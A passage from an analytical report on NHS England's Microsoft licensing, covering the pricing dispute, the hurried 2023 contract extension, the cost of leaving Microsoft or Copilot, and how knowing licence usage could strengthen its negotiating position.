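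Microsoft replied that the NHS buys through a national pricing framework negotiated by the government, "ensuring both transparency and value for money". It also said its work with the NHS saves staff time and achieves substantial savings. The public cannot see what the NHS pays per licence, though the framework may well be transparent to the officials who use it. Outsiders therefore can't confirm Niblett's charge or Microsoft's claim of good value. Publishing the price per licence, alongside what other large employers pay, would do much to settle the dispute.

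### What happens at renewal

Niblett's broader point about lock-in is that once an organisation relies on a supplier, the supplier can raise its prices up to roughly the cost and trouble of leaving. That point does not depend on whether Microsoft has overcharged so far.

NHS England nearly ran out of time when it last renewed the national deal. Two large contracts were due to end in April 2023 and negotiations appeared to be unfinished, so it paid £8 million for one more month, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE extends Microsoft national licensing deal for £8m for one month* (2023). The Contracts Finder notice (2023) for Bytes's part of the extension shows that NHS England awarded it on 26 April, five days before it began. NHS England could hardly have let the licences lapse, because staff would have lost their email and Teams.

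In December 2025 an MP asked the government what assurances it had about Microsoft's future prices. In his answer, the digital minister, Ian Murray, cited none and referred only to the discounts and favourable terms in the UK public sector's current arrangement (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2025).

Leaving Microsoft altogether would be a huge job. The NHS would have to move the mailboxes and files of more than 1.7 million NHS.net Connect users, rebuild the permissions on those files, reconnect other software that relies on Microsoft accounts, and run two systems side by side during the move. If 1.5 million staff each spent one day learning the new programs, their time would be worth about £281 million, well over a year's cost of the present office software. (This too is time, not cash.)

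The UK Health Security Agency, a separate public body, reached a similar conclusion when it renewed its licences. In its contract notice, quoted in UKAuthority's *UKHSA extends Microsoft licensing contract with Trustmarque*, the agency wrote that there was "no real alternative to Microsoft products readily available" and that a move would take many years. It had a reason to stress this because it was justifying a renewal, but it is probably right about how long a move would take. The 2023 NHS contract includes a schedule on exit management, but the contract is with the reseller Bytes, so the schedule may be more useful for changing reseller than for leaving Microsoft.

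Dropping Copilot alone would be much easier, at least at first. The letters and spreadsheets it helped to write would still open in Word and Excel, and staff could take their prompting skills to another assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Copilot uses, also sell their own assistants. But a rival would still need permission to search NHS mail and files, as well as new data protection and clinical safety checks.

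Agents would make it harder for a trust to leave Copilot. If a trust builds 40 of them in Copilot Studio and then leaves, it will have to rebuild each one elsewhere, and the person who wrote the instructions may no longer work there. A trust can limit the problem by keeping a plain copy of every agent's instructions and sources outside Microsoft's tools.

NHS England will be in a stronger negotiating position if it knows how many licences staff use. If half are idle, it can renew 250,000 and save about £60 million a year in cash at the current reported price. It should be wary of negotiating from the value of staff time. At 17 minutes a day, that value is about £1,560 per person per year, so Microsoft could charge six times as much and the licence would still appear to pay for itself. At that price, the NHS would have to find another £600 million a year.
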